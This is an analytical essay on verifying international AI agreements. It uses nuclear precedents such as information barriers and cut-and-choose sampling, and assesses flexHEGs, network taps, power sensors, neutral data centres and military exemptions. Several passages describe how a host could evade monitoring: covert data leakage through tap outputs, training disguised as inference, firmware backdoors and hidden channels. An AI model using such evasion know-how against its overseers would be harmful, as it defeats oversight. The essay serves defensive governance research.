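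The experts built and demonstrated a prototype, and the parties had largely settled how inspections would begin at Mayak in Russia and the Savannah River site in the United States. In 2002 their joint working group reported "no technical problem" that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out the task. Cliff and colleagues are less satisfied, because the parties had not decided how an inspector could be sure that nobody had tampered with the equipment, or what would happen if an object failed. If the IAEA built the equipment, the two governments might need 18 months to review it. The working group preferred to have the governments build several copies. The IAEA would take away a sample of these to examine and would seal the rest.

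The initiative ended for political reasons before anyone had to settle those questions. The Americans wanted to submit whole pits, the plutonium cores of warheads, while the Russians wanted to melt theirs into two-kilogram balls first. Russia's representative at the IAEA could not get permission from Moscow to negotiate an agreement. A separate American-Russian deal on disposing of plutonium, signed in 2000, drew attention and momentum away from the initiative. The parties were still close to a model agreement in November 2001, but the Bush and Putin administrations were less interested in the initiative than their predecessors had been. They decided, as Shea later summarized it, to "end the effort, call it a success, and walk away".

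Scientists continued the technical work and demonstrated another prototype in 2009. Shea and Rockwood argue in *Nuclear Disarmament* that the model agreement could still be a basis for new ones.

### A detector from Britain and Norway

Britain and Norway began building a detector together in 2007, the first time that a country with nuclear weapons and a country without them had attempted such research jointly. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes a June 2009 exercise in which Norway played a nuclear power dismantling a mock bomb and Britain played the inspectors checking that it did so. The bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium, so neither team could give away a real weapon secret.

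Each country built a copy of the detector from a joint design. A germanium sensor recorded gamma-ray energies, an electronic unit compared them with those of the declared material, and a light turned green or red. The unit then deleted the data. The detector ran on batteries and used standard commercial parts arranged in modules. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to replace any module and then examine the one removed. After the measurement, they could potentially examine every module except the one that had processed the data.

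The inspectors used the detector four times, and each time it confirmed the pretend plutonium. Their seals had glitter set in adhesive, which made a random pattern nobody could copy, but some of the seals peeled off painted walls. Vehicles were almost impossible to seal properly. The inspectors could not seal some of the host's tools because the host needed to use them, and these tools were under covers that could also have hidden radioactive material. At times the inspectors outnumbered the host's staff, and some could have taken measurements unsupervised.

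The host supplied all the inspection equipment used in the high-security area, and the teams also only pretended to certify and authenticate it. Both teams reported high confidence at the end, which is encouraging, but they were allies who wanted the exercise to succeed, and they had skipped the step that would probably take rivals the most time.

A second exercise, at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment in December 2010, put more emphasis on the host's security. This time Britain played the host, withholding building plans and refusing to discuss how its containers were made. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the inspectors could not judge whether their seals and detector would work, or identify ways someone might remove material. They left with an incomplete picture of the building. A data centre's host could also protect its secrets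 by withholding the floor plan, but inspectors could not then rule out another room full of chips.

The detector improved after 2010. In autumn 2012 the researchers tested it on samples of several hundred grams of plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland. They then made the analysis more accurate and tested the detector again in 2014 on internationally recognised standard samples. By 2015 it could confirm in a laboratory that plutonium was weapons-grade.

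The team also wrote the software in both Ada and assembly code to find out which version would be easier to authenticate. Programmers can read Ada fairly easily, but a compiler has to translate it into machine instructions and could introduce something that is not in the original. Assembly code is much closer to what the processor runs, so an inspector who reads it can check more of what the detector does, but the reading is tedious and takes many more hours.

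### Why information barriers have not reached routine use

Neither project put an information barrier into routine use on warheads. The British-Norwegian paper from 2015 calls its detector "a research tool" and says several factors would probably make it hard to deploy. A detector that works in a laboratory may take too long to set up in a warhead facility, or may break the safety rules for rooms with explosives. The parties would also need to know which treaty the device was for before they could decide what it should measure.

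A green light also doesn't solve what researchers call the initialization problem. It shows that a container holds something consistent with a nuclear weapon, but not that the object is the warhead the host declared. A dishonest host could present a suitable lump of plutonium and keep the real warhead elsewhere. Documents about the warhead's history can help, but the host supplies those as well. Verifiers of AI chips would have a version of this problem, since a perfectly accurate meter on 5,000 declared chips would not detect chips the host never declared.

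Lack of demand probably mattered at least as much as these difficulties. American-Russian treaties mostly limited missiles, bombers and deployed warheads, which inspectors could count without measuring their contents, so no government had to finish an information barrier to get a treaty it wanted. Research has continued anyway. *A retrospective paper looking back 25 years at the U.S.-RF-IAEA Trilateral Initiative* notes that the US government is funding several programmes to prepare experts for future agreements. According to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, Norway has shared the lessons of its work with Britain through an international partnership on disarmament verification.

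### Dismantling a random sample

The Trilateral group's preference for several copies is an example of what cryptographers call "cut and choose". One side builds several identical devices, and the other picks some at random and takes them apart. The rest go into use. The builder does not know in advance which devices the other side will pick, so tampering with any of them is risky.

Suppose the host builds ten detectors and the verifier dismantles five. There are 252 ways to choose the five. If the host has altered three detectors, the verifier misses all of them only if it chooses all five from the seven unaltered ones, which can happen in 21 ways. The chance of missing all three is therefore 21/252, or about 8 per cent. The table gives the chances for other numbers, and also the chance that a verifier that needs only one detector misses every altered device and then installs one of them.

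| Altered devices out of ten | All escape the inspection | All escape and the verifier installs one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 22% | 9% |
| 3 | 8% | 5% |
| 4 | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 6 or more | 0% | 0% |

A host that needed only one false reading would do best to alter a single detector, but it would have a one in ten chance of succeeding and a one in two chance of being caught. Few governments would take that risk if being caught would end a treaty. When the verifier builds the devices, the same method protects the host, but the host does the dismantling.

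The calculation assumes that the examiners will recognise an altered device. It also assumes that some of the devices are unaltered, so the method fails if every unit has the same flaw. If all ten of the Soviet silo sensors had the same second key, the Americans could have compared five of them and found no difference. To detect the flaw, they would have had to notice the key in a single unit and understand what it was for.

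Opening more samples does little to reveal a flaw that every unit shares. If a laboratory has a 20 per cent chance of recognising the flaw in one unit, its chance after opening five identical units is still close to 20 per cent, because it is looking at the same thing five times. If five laboratories each had a 20 per cent chance and used truly independent methods, there would be a 67 per cent chance that at least one recognised the flaw. A ministry looking for shared flaws should therefore spend its money on different examiners and on access to the design.

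### From a radiation detector to an AI chip

The British and Norwegian engineers could keep their detector simple because it had only one function. Nvidia's H100 chip has about 80 billion transistors, so checking one per second would take more than 2,500 years. Machines can photograph the circuits much faster, but they have to destroy the chip layer by layer, and examiners would then need to compare the images with a design that Nvidia keeps secret.

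Shared flaws are also the main worry with commercial chips. The factory prints every chip of a given design from the same patterns, and Nvidia sends the same firmware to many customers. An intelligence agency that wanted a backdoor in a ministry's chips might put it in all of them. Even if examiners found nothing, the next firmware update could change the chip's behaviour without changing the hardware.

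Another advantage of the detector is that it spends only a short time beside a sealed container and shows only a green or red light. The host can then keep the module that processed the data. A GPU works on the ministry's secrets all day and normally sends large amounts of data to other machines, so the host cannot limit its output to a single light without making it useless. The nuclear experience is therefore an argument for a small, separate meter rather than a verification function inside the GPU, and some designs for AI data centres take that approach.

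Random selection would still help a verifier who suspects that the host has altered or swapped some chips. The Trilateral group planned its samples around what it called "the 1 percent solution", which treated the loss of about 1 per cent of the monitored stock as potentially serious. For a ministry with 5,000 chips, 1 per cent would be 50 chips. If 50 had been altered or swapped, an inspector who examined 300 chips at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. The inspector could check serial numbers and signed device reports without destroying any chips, although cleverly altered ones might pass.

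### How far the nuclear precedent reaches

Baker (2023) draws a more optimistic comparison in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, a study of treaties that would set rules for training large AI models. Baker considers mechanisms built into advanced chips, such as a record of each chip's activity that would show any tampering. Baker argues that with enough preparation, the secrecy problems would be no worse than those governments managed in nuclear arms control.

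There are strong precedents for disclosing locations. Nearly all states agreed to tell the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities were. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, told each other the locations of nuclear weapon bases under the 1987 INF Treaty, START I and New START. A defence ministry that refused to disclose its data centre's location would be asking for more secrecy than the two superpowers had for those bases.

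Governments also let inspectors come close to secret objects. Under New START, the host opened the front end of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so inspectors could count them without seeing technical details. Some states accepted IAEA cameras near sensitive uranium centrifuges, with restrictions such as a ban on live transmission off-site. Hosts escorted inspectors, checked their equipment and provided some of it themselves. The inspectors could test the equipment against known standards to check for sabotage.

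These arrangements developed gradually. The IAEA began with research reactors and extended its checks to all declared nuclear facilities over the 1960s. The superpowers allowed inspections for intermediate-range missiles before allowing them for long-range ones. Baker suggests that an early, limited system for AI could similarly give governments experience while less is at stake. A government might first accept checks in a commercial data centre, then use the results to decide what it could tolerate in a military one.

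The record of detecting violations is good but uneven. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest widely used systems for verifying treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Russian forces, and test bans. Weaker systems did fail. Before 1991, inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities while a secret weapons programme ran in buildings next door. States strengthened the rules after the programme was discovered, which explains some of the later success.

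Baker's conclusion depends on two preparations. The harder one is developing affordable, secure ways to check chips while protecting the host's data. The other is setting up an initial verification system with flexible legal powers, which governments could strengthen later. Checking methods that met the first requirement would largely solve the secrecy problem, so a conclusion that depends on having them comes close to assuming its answer. The paper makes clear that this work remains to be done. It also covers only very large training runs in data centres, and leaves aside other reasons why negotiations might fail.

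The successful precedents mostly involved counting missiles, visiting known buildings and accounting for nuclear material. They show that rivals will accept inspectors near their secrets, which is useful evidence for audits of AI chips but much weaker evidence for a mechanism that reads activity from inside a chip. The closest nuclear equivalent to such a mechanism is the information barrier. Researchers have solved many of its technical problems over decades of work, but it is not in routine use on warheads and no treaty includes it.

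START I contained another concession that military hosts of AI chips would probably want. Either country could suspend almost the whole verification system while it moved its nuclear forces to protect them in a crisis. The parties expected such moves to be rare but set no limit on their frequency or length. A similar clause for AI chips would let a ministry stop all reporting during a war. In three months without checks, a ministry with 5,000 chips could perform about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, less than half the threshold in the 2023 American order. A site with 50,000 chips would pass that threshold in about three weeks. A verifier would therefore have reason to insist on a time limit, or on sealed meters that kept counting during the crisis and released their totals afterward.

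## Proposals for AI agreements that would reach sensitive facilities

Researchers have begun designing ways to verify international agreements that would cap the size of AI training runs or require safety tests before a state deploys a model. No such agreement is in force, so the proposals are still plans and early prototypes, and no government has yet had to accept one. The proposals differ most in how they treat military computing. Some would put monitoring equipment in military data centres, one would let the host hide the data centre while proving what happens inside it, and others could exempt some sites.

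In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that future treaties may need to regulate that work in detail. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, the same effort would improve the prospects for verification only from "very limited" to "limited". Agreements might therefore cover a defence ministry's data centres long before its drones.

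### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) is a trusted processor that sits beside an AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor monitors the chip's work, compares it with agreed rules and signs a statement of the result. Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest in *Part III* of a series on flexHEGs that verifying government and military data centres could matter even more than verifying commercial ones. They think a government or military data centre could be entirely air-gapped, so that only short statements of compliance would ever leave it.

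They give the related example of a biological laboratory that analyses dangerous data on powerful GPUs. The laboratory could prove that it was not training a powerful AI model on the data, without revealing what it was studying. It would also need safeguards to stop anyone from taking the data elsewhere for processing.

Both sides would have to trust the guarantee processor and the enclosure. Aarne and Petrie doubt that existing commercial security modules would be good enough, because their makers plan for weaker attackers and hurry to market. States could design new ones together and justify every choice, which would make it hard for anyone to secretly add a weakness. If they could not cooperate that closely, each bloc could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one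 would be of little use without a matching one in the other.

Aarne and Petrie suggest, as an illustration, that this duplication might raise the cost of the security equipment from 5 per cent of the chip's cost to 10 per cent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts the price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000. At that price, equipping 50,000 chips would cost roughly $80 million with one guarantee processor each and $160 million with two.

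The ministry would have to trust the factory as well. Aarne and Petrie want international inspectors at the plants, independent tests of every guarantee processor, and close examination of a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If an adversary had compromised n devices, the chance that the sample included at least one of them would be

1 − 0.999<sup>n</sup>.

Sampling has a 63 per cent chance of detecting tampering if 1,000 devices are compromised, but under 10 per cent if 100 are. It therefore offers some protection against a host hiding a large training run, which would require tampering with many devices. It offers little protection against the theft of a model, for which Aarne and Petrie say one compromised device may be enough.

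A flexHEG can also enforce rules. It could stop a chip from working without a renewed licence, or let each bloc disable much of the other's AI computing. Aarne and Petrie think this mutual power to disable would give a country that has fallen behind leverage to press the leader to slow down or share its technology. A defence ministry would see it as a foreign kill switch. A flexHEG that only reports protects less against a sudden breach, because either side can stop cooperating at any moment, but nobody could use it to turn off the ministry's computers during a war.

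The same authors consider putting flexHEGs in drones and other weapons, but call the idea speculative. A state might replace the chip with an unrestricted one when a war began, and foreign inspectors would have to check the installation without learning too much about the rest of the weapon.

### Six layers, and the gaps in chip security

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, taps on the network, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence gathering by national agencies. A complete version of any layer should be able to verify compliance on its own, so an agreement could survive if one layer failed or a host refused it.

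Fewer of these layers would work in a secret facility. Harack and colleagues expect whistleblower programmes to help in open fields such as academic research, but not in militaries or secret government projects, where the host can choose loyal staff and pressure them. Interviews have the same weakness and could also reveal more than the host agreed to disclose. Intelligence agencies do not need the host's consent, but Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear. Verification would then depend mainly on the three technical layers, which are the least ready.

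For the layer inside the chip, Baker and colleagues list four pieces of work that remain to be done:

1. Engineers need a way to confirm which code, model and data a chip is handling, even if the host tries to disguise them.
2. They need a way to scan a finished chip and check that its circuits match the published design.
3. They need open, thoroughly vetted designs for tamper-proofing, for secure boot (which lets a chip start only with approved software) and for confidential computing (which lets an agreed program process data that the other party cannot read).
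4. Chipmakers then have to build those designs into their leading AI chips.

The last item is both a commercial and a technical problem, and states might also have to replace the insecure chips they already own. Some of these features exist in a weaker form. The UK AI Security Institute has used confidential computing in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic to run private safety tests. But the participants were cooperating, and Baker and colleagues expect that a capable attacker could break current versions. They think a determined host could probably get around all three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

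The scheme proposed by Baker and colleagues covers only work that occupies thousands of chips for months. It could support a rule against training very large models on weapons data, but they note that small models may often be enough for narrow military purposes. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is more hopeful about computing limits. It calls for a system to monitor computing in military AI development across participating nations, and hypothesises that computing power is a better indicator of risk in military AI than in AI generally. If Baker and colleagues are right about narrow uses, a ministry could accept a limit on large training runs without giving up much military capability, but the limit would give other countries little protection from its smaller systems.

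### Re-running work in a jointly trusted data centre

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey from MIRI, consider how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with a bilateral agreement. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the task as finding out where AI chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting AIs can do. To establish how a host uses its chips, the verifier could repeat some of the host's work:

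1. The host keeps a register of the jobs its chips perform, with the code and data needed to repeat them.
2. The verifier selects parts of some jobs.
3. A data centre that both sides trust runs those parts again and compares the results with the host's records.
4. The verifier subtracts the confirmed chip-hours from the total that the host's chips could have supplied. The remainder must be too small for a banned training run.

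Accounting for a facility's chip use is demanding if the limit on training runs is low. MIRI's draft treaty would ban runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A run of that size takes about 700,000 chip-hours if each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and works at 40 per cent of that speed. A ministry with 5,000 such chips has 3.6 million chip-hours in a thirty-day month. If it could account for 90 per cent of them, the other 360,000 a month would be enough for a banned run in about two months.

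Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted data centre "a tall order". Harack and colleagues describe how one might work. A third country would host it, and both sides would inspect the building, monitor the hardware and approve anything that entered or left. The host's files would arrive encrypted, agreed programs would test them, and the verifier would learn only the results. Each side might keep the right to wipe the computers if someone attacked the site.

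Some judgements might need human assessors. Harack and colleagues suggest that they could examine selected material inside the data centre and send out a single yes-or-no bit for each judgement. Assessors' memories can't be wiped afterwards as a computer's can, so the agreement might bar them from working for governments or AI companies for some years. In an extreme case they might have to live in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most situations.

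A neutral data centre requires more of a military than a flexHEG does, because the military's models and data have to leave the country. Baker and colleagues' proposal for small trusted clusters might allow a version inside the country's borders, but the verifier would have to rely on seals and monitoring to protect equipment in a building that the country could seize. Harack and colleagues think construction of a neutral data centre could begin immediately, although nobody has published robust solutions to its security problems. They consider its feasibility a major uncertainty for the field.

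### Equipment outside the chip

Harack and colleagues consider verification equipment outside the AI chip more politically promising than mechanisms on it, because neither side can fully inspect an advanced chip. A network tap or power meter has a much narrower job, so it can run on older, simpler chips that the two sides could inspect or manufacture together. The host would not need Nvidia's designs to satisfy itself that the device was not a backdoor.

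Equipment outside the chips could also arrive sooner than new features inside them. Harack and colleagues estimate that states might design, build and deploy it with as little as several months of focused effort. New features inside AI chips would take years, because manufacturers would have to redesign the chips and customers would have to replace their old ones. Baker and colleagues say some taps and sensors could be added to existing hardware. Scher and Thiergart think one form of flexHEG could be ready to add to existing chips after less than two years of design and testing.

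Features inside the chip are closest to the computation and may be harder to tamper with, and Baker and colleagues expect them eventually to have the smallest margins of error. Harack and colleagues would therefore combine existing confidential-computing features with network equipment where possible, so that a cheater would have to defeat two different systems.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) gives the most detailed recent design for a network tap. The tap records hashes of a cluster's traffic so that the verifier can later check them against the original data. The host gets a copy of everything the verifier receives, so it can confirm that only hashes are leaving. If the host misreported one record in 1,000, checking 3,200 random records would have about a 96 per cent chance of revealing it.

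The design also guards against hidden messages of the kind that Simmons found in the Soviet silo sensor. Network traffic contains numbers that have to be unpredictable, and whoever chose them could use them to encode a message. Each side therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two, so neither side can control the result. If the host submits 0110 and the verifier submits 1011, the device compares them bit by bit, writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match, and gets 1101.

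Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with the parts costing less than the labor. They have not yet tested a complete physical version. In the worst case, a host could still smuggle out about 40 megabits per second in the outputs of a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, enough to remove a one-terabyte model in under three days. At the same rate per chip, a ministry with 5,000 chips would need about three months. Cankaya and colleagues hope to reduce this leakage by making the outputs exactly reproducible, so that any unexplained variation stands out.

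That figure is a risk to the verifier, because the host would be the one hiding something. The host would worry about spies, because it must store the data behind the hashes for as long as the agreement requires, and an archive of everything that entered or left a military cluster would be an attractive target.

The tap also fits a commercial data centre better than a military one. Cankaya and colleagues assume the cluster serves outside customers, so the results of a banned job have to cross the tap to be useful. Military analysts might work inside the monitored perimeter and use the results there. To catch that, the verifier would need controls on staff or more taps between the machines, and those taps would record more sensitive traffic. Cankaya and colleagues are working on internal taps separately.

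Baker and colleagues would use sensor measurements such as power consumption to estimate how much work the chips did, then check that the declared jobs added up to that total. This would not require reading the traffic. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measured the current flowing into an Nvidia H200 during training, inference and non-AI work. Some recordings included training hidden inside declared inference, a deception a verifier would have to detect. A military cluster would be a much harder test because it would have thousands of chips and an operator who could keep adapting. Scher and Thiergart expected that classifying workloads by their power use would be difficult against a state, but easier if the host granted temporary access to its code.

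Very detailed power readings can also reveal the host's secrets. Harack and colleagues warn that taking 1,000 readings per second from a GPU can leak data from the model running on it, even with confidential computing switched on. The H200 recordings are labelled 10 MHz, or ten million readings per second. A ministry could reasonably refuse to let such readings leave the building. It might accept a sensor behind an information barrier, or one that released only a daily total.

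| Equipment | Who would build it | Time needed | What leaves the site | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG | Both blocs, together or in duplicate | Under two years to design and test one version | A statement of compliance | One compromised device could release a model |
| New features inside AI chips | Chip companies such as Nvidia and Huawei | Several years | Signed records of activity | Neither side can fully inspect a finished chip |
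| Network tap | Each side supplies parts that it trusts | A few months for a demonstration | Hashes, then some of the data behind them | Up to 40 megabits per second in the worst case |
| Power sensors | Both sides, or a maker they have vetted | Perhaps months, but the analysis is unfinished | Readings or a total | Coarse readings miss cheating and fine ones can expose secrets |

### A data centre in a shipping container

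Some militaries might agree to reveal what their chips are doing but not where they are. Harack and colleagues suggest putting a small data centre in a standard shipping container. Both sides would inspect and seal the hardware at a joint facility, and the host could then move the container to a secret location. Monitoring equipment inside would keep sending evidence through the host's network, which would disguise where the signals came from. If contact stopped for longer than an agreed period, the host would have to bring the container back for inspection.

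The sensor readings might reveal the container's location, so Harack and colleagues propose shielding the container, using less precise sensors and keeping the raw readings inside protected analysis systems. Repairs would also be difficult, because the host would have to either leave a broken chip in place or return the whole container to the joint facility. The host might therefore install spare capacity. Harack and colleagues call the proposal "highly speculative" and are unsure whether states would accept detailed records of everything military hardware does.

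They also describe a simpler bargain, in which states would use the hidden containers only for inference and do all major training in large data centres at known locations. A country that broke the agreement would put its training facilities at risk of attack but keep its mobile military systems. Its rivals would have less to gain from striking first, since they could not expect to destroy those systems. This seems easier to accept than full monitoring of the containers, and it protects a military's ability to use AI in a war while exposing the training that could change the balance of power.

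### What 50,000 exempt chips could do

An agreement could instead exempt military sites, for example by covering only civilian AI or by letting each government nominate a limited number of sites. Harack and colleagues list "initial exemptions" among the ways to introduce an agreement gradually. A state could ask to keep a few sites or jobs out of some checks, and the limits could tighten over time. If a perfect system covered 80 per cent of a country's computing and nothing covered the rest, they say, how worried a verifier should be would depend on the agreement's political purpose.

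It also depends on how much the exempt chips can do. Suppose a government exempts 50,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and runs them at 40 per cent of that speed. Together they perform

50,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 = 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second.

They would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the reporting threshold in the 2023 American executive order, in about 58 days, and the 10<sup>24</sup> limit in MIRI's draft treaty in 14 hours. The table gives the times for smaller exemptions.

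| Exempt chips | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Time to 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 14 hours | 58 days |
| 5,000 | 6 days | 19 months |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 16 | 5 years | 495 years |

The last row shows why the draft treaty would prohibit more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Under a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, almost any exemption large enough to be useful to a military would also allow a banned training run. An agreement that only banned runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations could allow several thousand exempt chips.

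### Capping and counting exempt chips

If negotiators wanted a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations to take at least a year, they could cap the exemption at about 7,900 chips. A reliable count of the exempt chips would then be enough to rule out completing such a run on them in less than a year, whatever the military used them for. The verifier would not need logs, taps or access to code. For a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the cap would be 79 chips.

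The cap would have to apply to the country's total. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train one model across several data centres with little loss of efficiency, so ten exempt sites with 5,000 chips each could be as useful as one with 50,000. The cap should also limit computing power instead of the number of chips, because replacing every chip with one twice as fast would halve the times in the table. Even then, the cap would weaken as better algorithms let developers build the same model with fewer operations. The parties would need to lower it regularly, and a military would probably resist giving up chips it already had.

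Counting exempt chips is less useful without a low cap on their number. If inspectors confirmed that a government had 50,000 exempt chips, those chips could perform at most about 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a year at 40 per cent utilisation. That is enough for six runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations each, and inspectors could not tell from the count whether any had taken place. But regular counts would show whether the military stock was growing, and would stop a government from explaining every missing civilian chip by saying that it had gone to an exempt site.

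That second benefit could be considerable, because existing records of who owns AI chips are incomplete. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but identified the facilities housing only 15 per cent of the total. Hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner. Uncounted chips could be a bigger problem than an exemption for 50,000 counted ones.

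Satellites could provide a rough check on large exempt sites. Koopmanschap and Barten say satellite surveillance reliably finds data centres above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. A site with 50,000 would use about five times that much power, so satellites would probably find it even if an exemption kept its work secret. A site with 5,000 chips could be too small to detect reliably, and the verifier would depend more on declarations, supply records and inspections.

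The host's own staff could do most of the counting, as Ukraine's forces did with donated weapons. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes remote video inspection as a relatively established method that is invasive mainly during setup. It suggests using export controls to test methods that later AI agreements could adopt, but notes that the methods detect violations and do not enforce compliance by themselves.

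Harack and colleagues propose a way to delay the most sensitive disclosures. The host could give the verifier a cryptographic commitment to a list of its exempt sites and their equipment. This would hide the list from the verifier while preventing the host from changing it unnoticed. The host would later reveal entries that the verifier chose, perhaps after moving the equipment, and the delay could shorten as trust grew. However, if the list was false, the verifier might not find out for months. Even an accurate count of the exempt equipment would reveal roughly what share of the country's AI computing went to the military.

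Limits on the connections between chips might allow a larger exemption. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast internal links but very slow links to anything outside. Running an existing model needs little outside communication, so the chips could still do that, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. A site with 50,000 chips would have about 390 such groups. One group working alone would take about 62 years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but only about seven and a half months to perform 10<sup>24</sup>. Inspectors would need access to the cables but not to any code. The approach would suit a military that mainly wanted to use AI models rather than train them. It could fail if developers found ways to train with much less communication.

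### Objections and the authors' replies

States might refuse any foreign or jointly built device in a secret facility, however carefully it is designed. China's treatment of the H20 and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic make this easy to believe. Scher and Thiergart avoid the problem by assuming substantial political will, and Scher and colleagues admit that the will for their treaty does not yet exist. Baker and colleagues argue that rivals have cooperated before when they faced extreme shared dangers, and that a crisis could change what governments will accept. Harack and colleagues place more weight on bargaining, since states can negotiate which sites an agreement covers, how long they may delay disclosures, and where the verification equipment sits. These arguments make agreement conceivable, but they are not evidence that a military would let the equipment in.

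Scher and Thiergart emphasise that physical inspections can often replace technology that is not ready. Militaries, though, may be less willing to admit an inspector to their facilities than to accept a sealed meter. To prepare for this, Harack and colleagues suggest keeping AI data centres away from other sensitive sites, since an inspector may learn much more from walking past an advanced weapon than from walking past racks of servers. A ministry could follow this advice when choosing its next site, before any treaty existed, and doing so would cost little compared with moving the servers later.

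*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) also recommends early preparation. It describes a hypothetical project, run by the US government, to build AI that matches or exceeds people at all intellectual work. It proposes a dedicated team within that project to develop verification technology, including mechanisms in chips, and work on standards with other countries. A government that had designed the equipment for its own secret project would have less reason to fear a hidden function in it, though other countries would then need to examine it.

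The objection to exemptions is that a cheating government would do its forbidden work in the exempt sites. Baker and colleagues' own reasoning supports this objection, since they treat a verification system as only about as strong as its weakest part. Harack and colleagues respond by limiting exemptions and tightening the limits over time. That works if the early limits are low enough to prevent the banned activity. Otherwise, the agreement may still slow a country down or reveal its civilian projects, but it cannot assure other countries that no banned activity has taken place.

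The hardest objection to answer is that chips cannot yet withstand attacks by states. Harack and colleagues largely accept it. They write that nobody believes any civilian AI data centre is robust against serious attacks by a capable state, and that reaching that level will take years. The problem affects neutral data centres as well as military ones. Harack and colleagues propose combining several systems that an attacker would have to defeat separately, and having people monitor the hardware.

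Koopmanschap and Barten add that if monitoring leaves too much doubt, the parties can, as a last resort, cut power to the chips and keep verifying that they are off. This is technically simple, but a defence ministry would be agreeing to lose the use of its computers whenever the evidence was unclear, and the paper does not address questions of sovereignty.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates periodic or surprise inspections as currently deployable. It also cites a stricter standard for auditing AI, which combines short-notice visits with hardware attestation, destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring for active deception. The researchers who proposed that standard say it is not yet technically or organisationally feasible. The parties to a military agreement signed today could therefore count chips and inspect buildings, but they could not be confident of catching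 a state determined to hide what its chips were computing.
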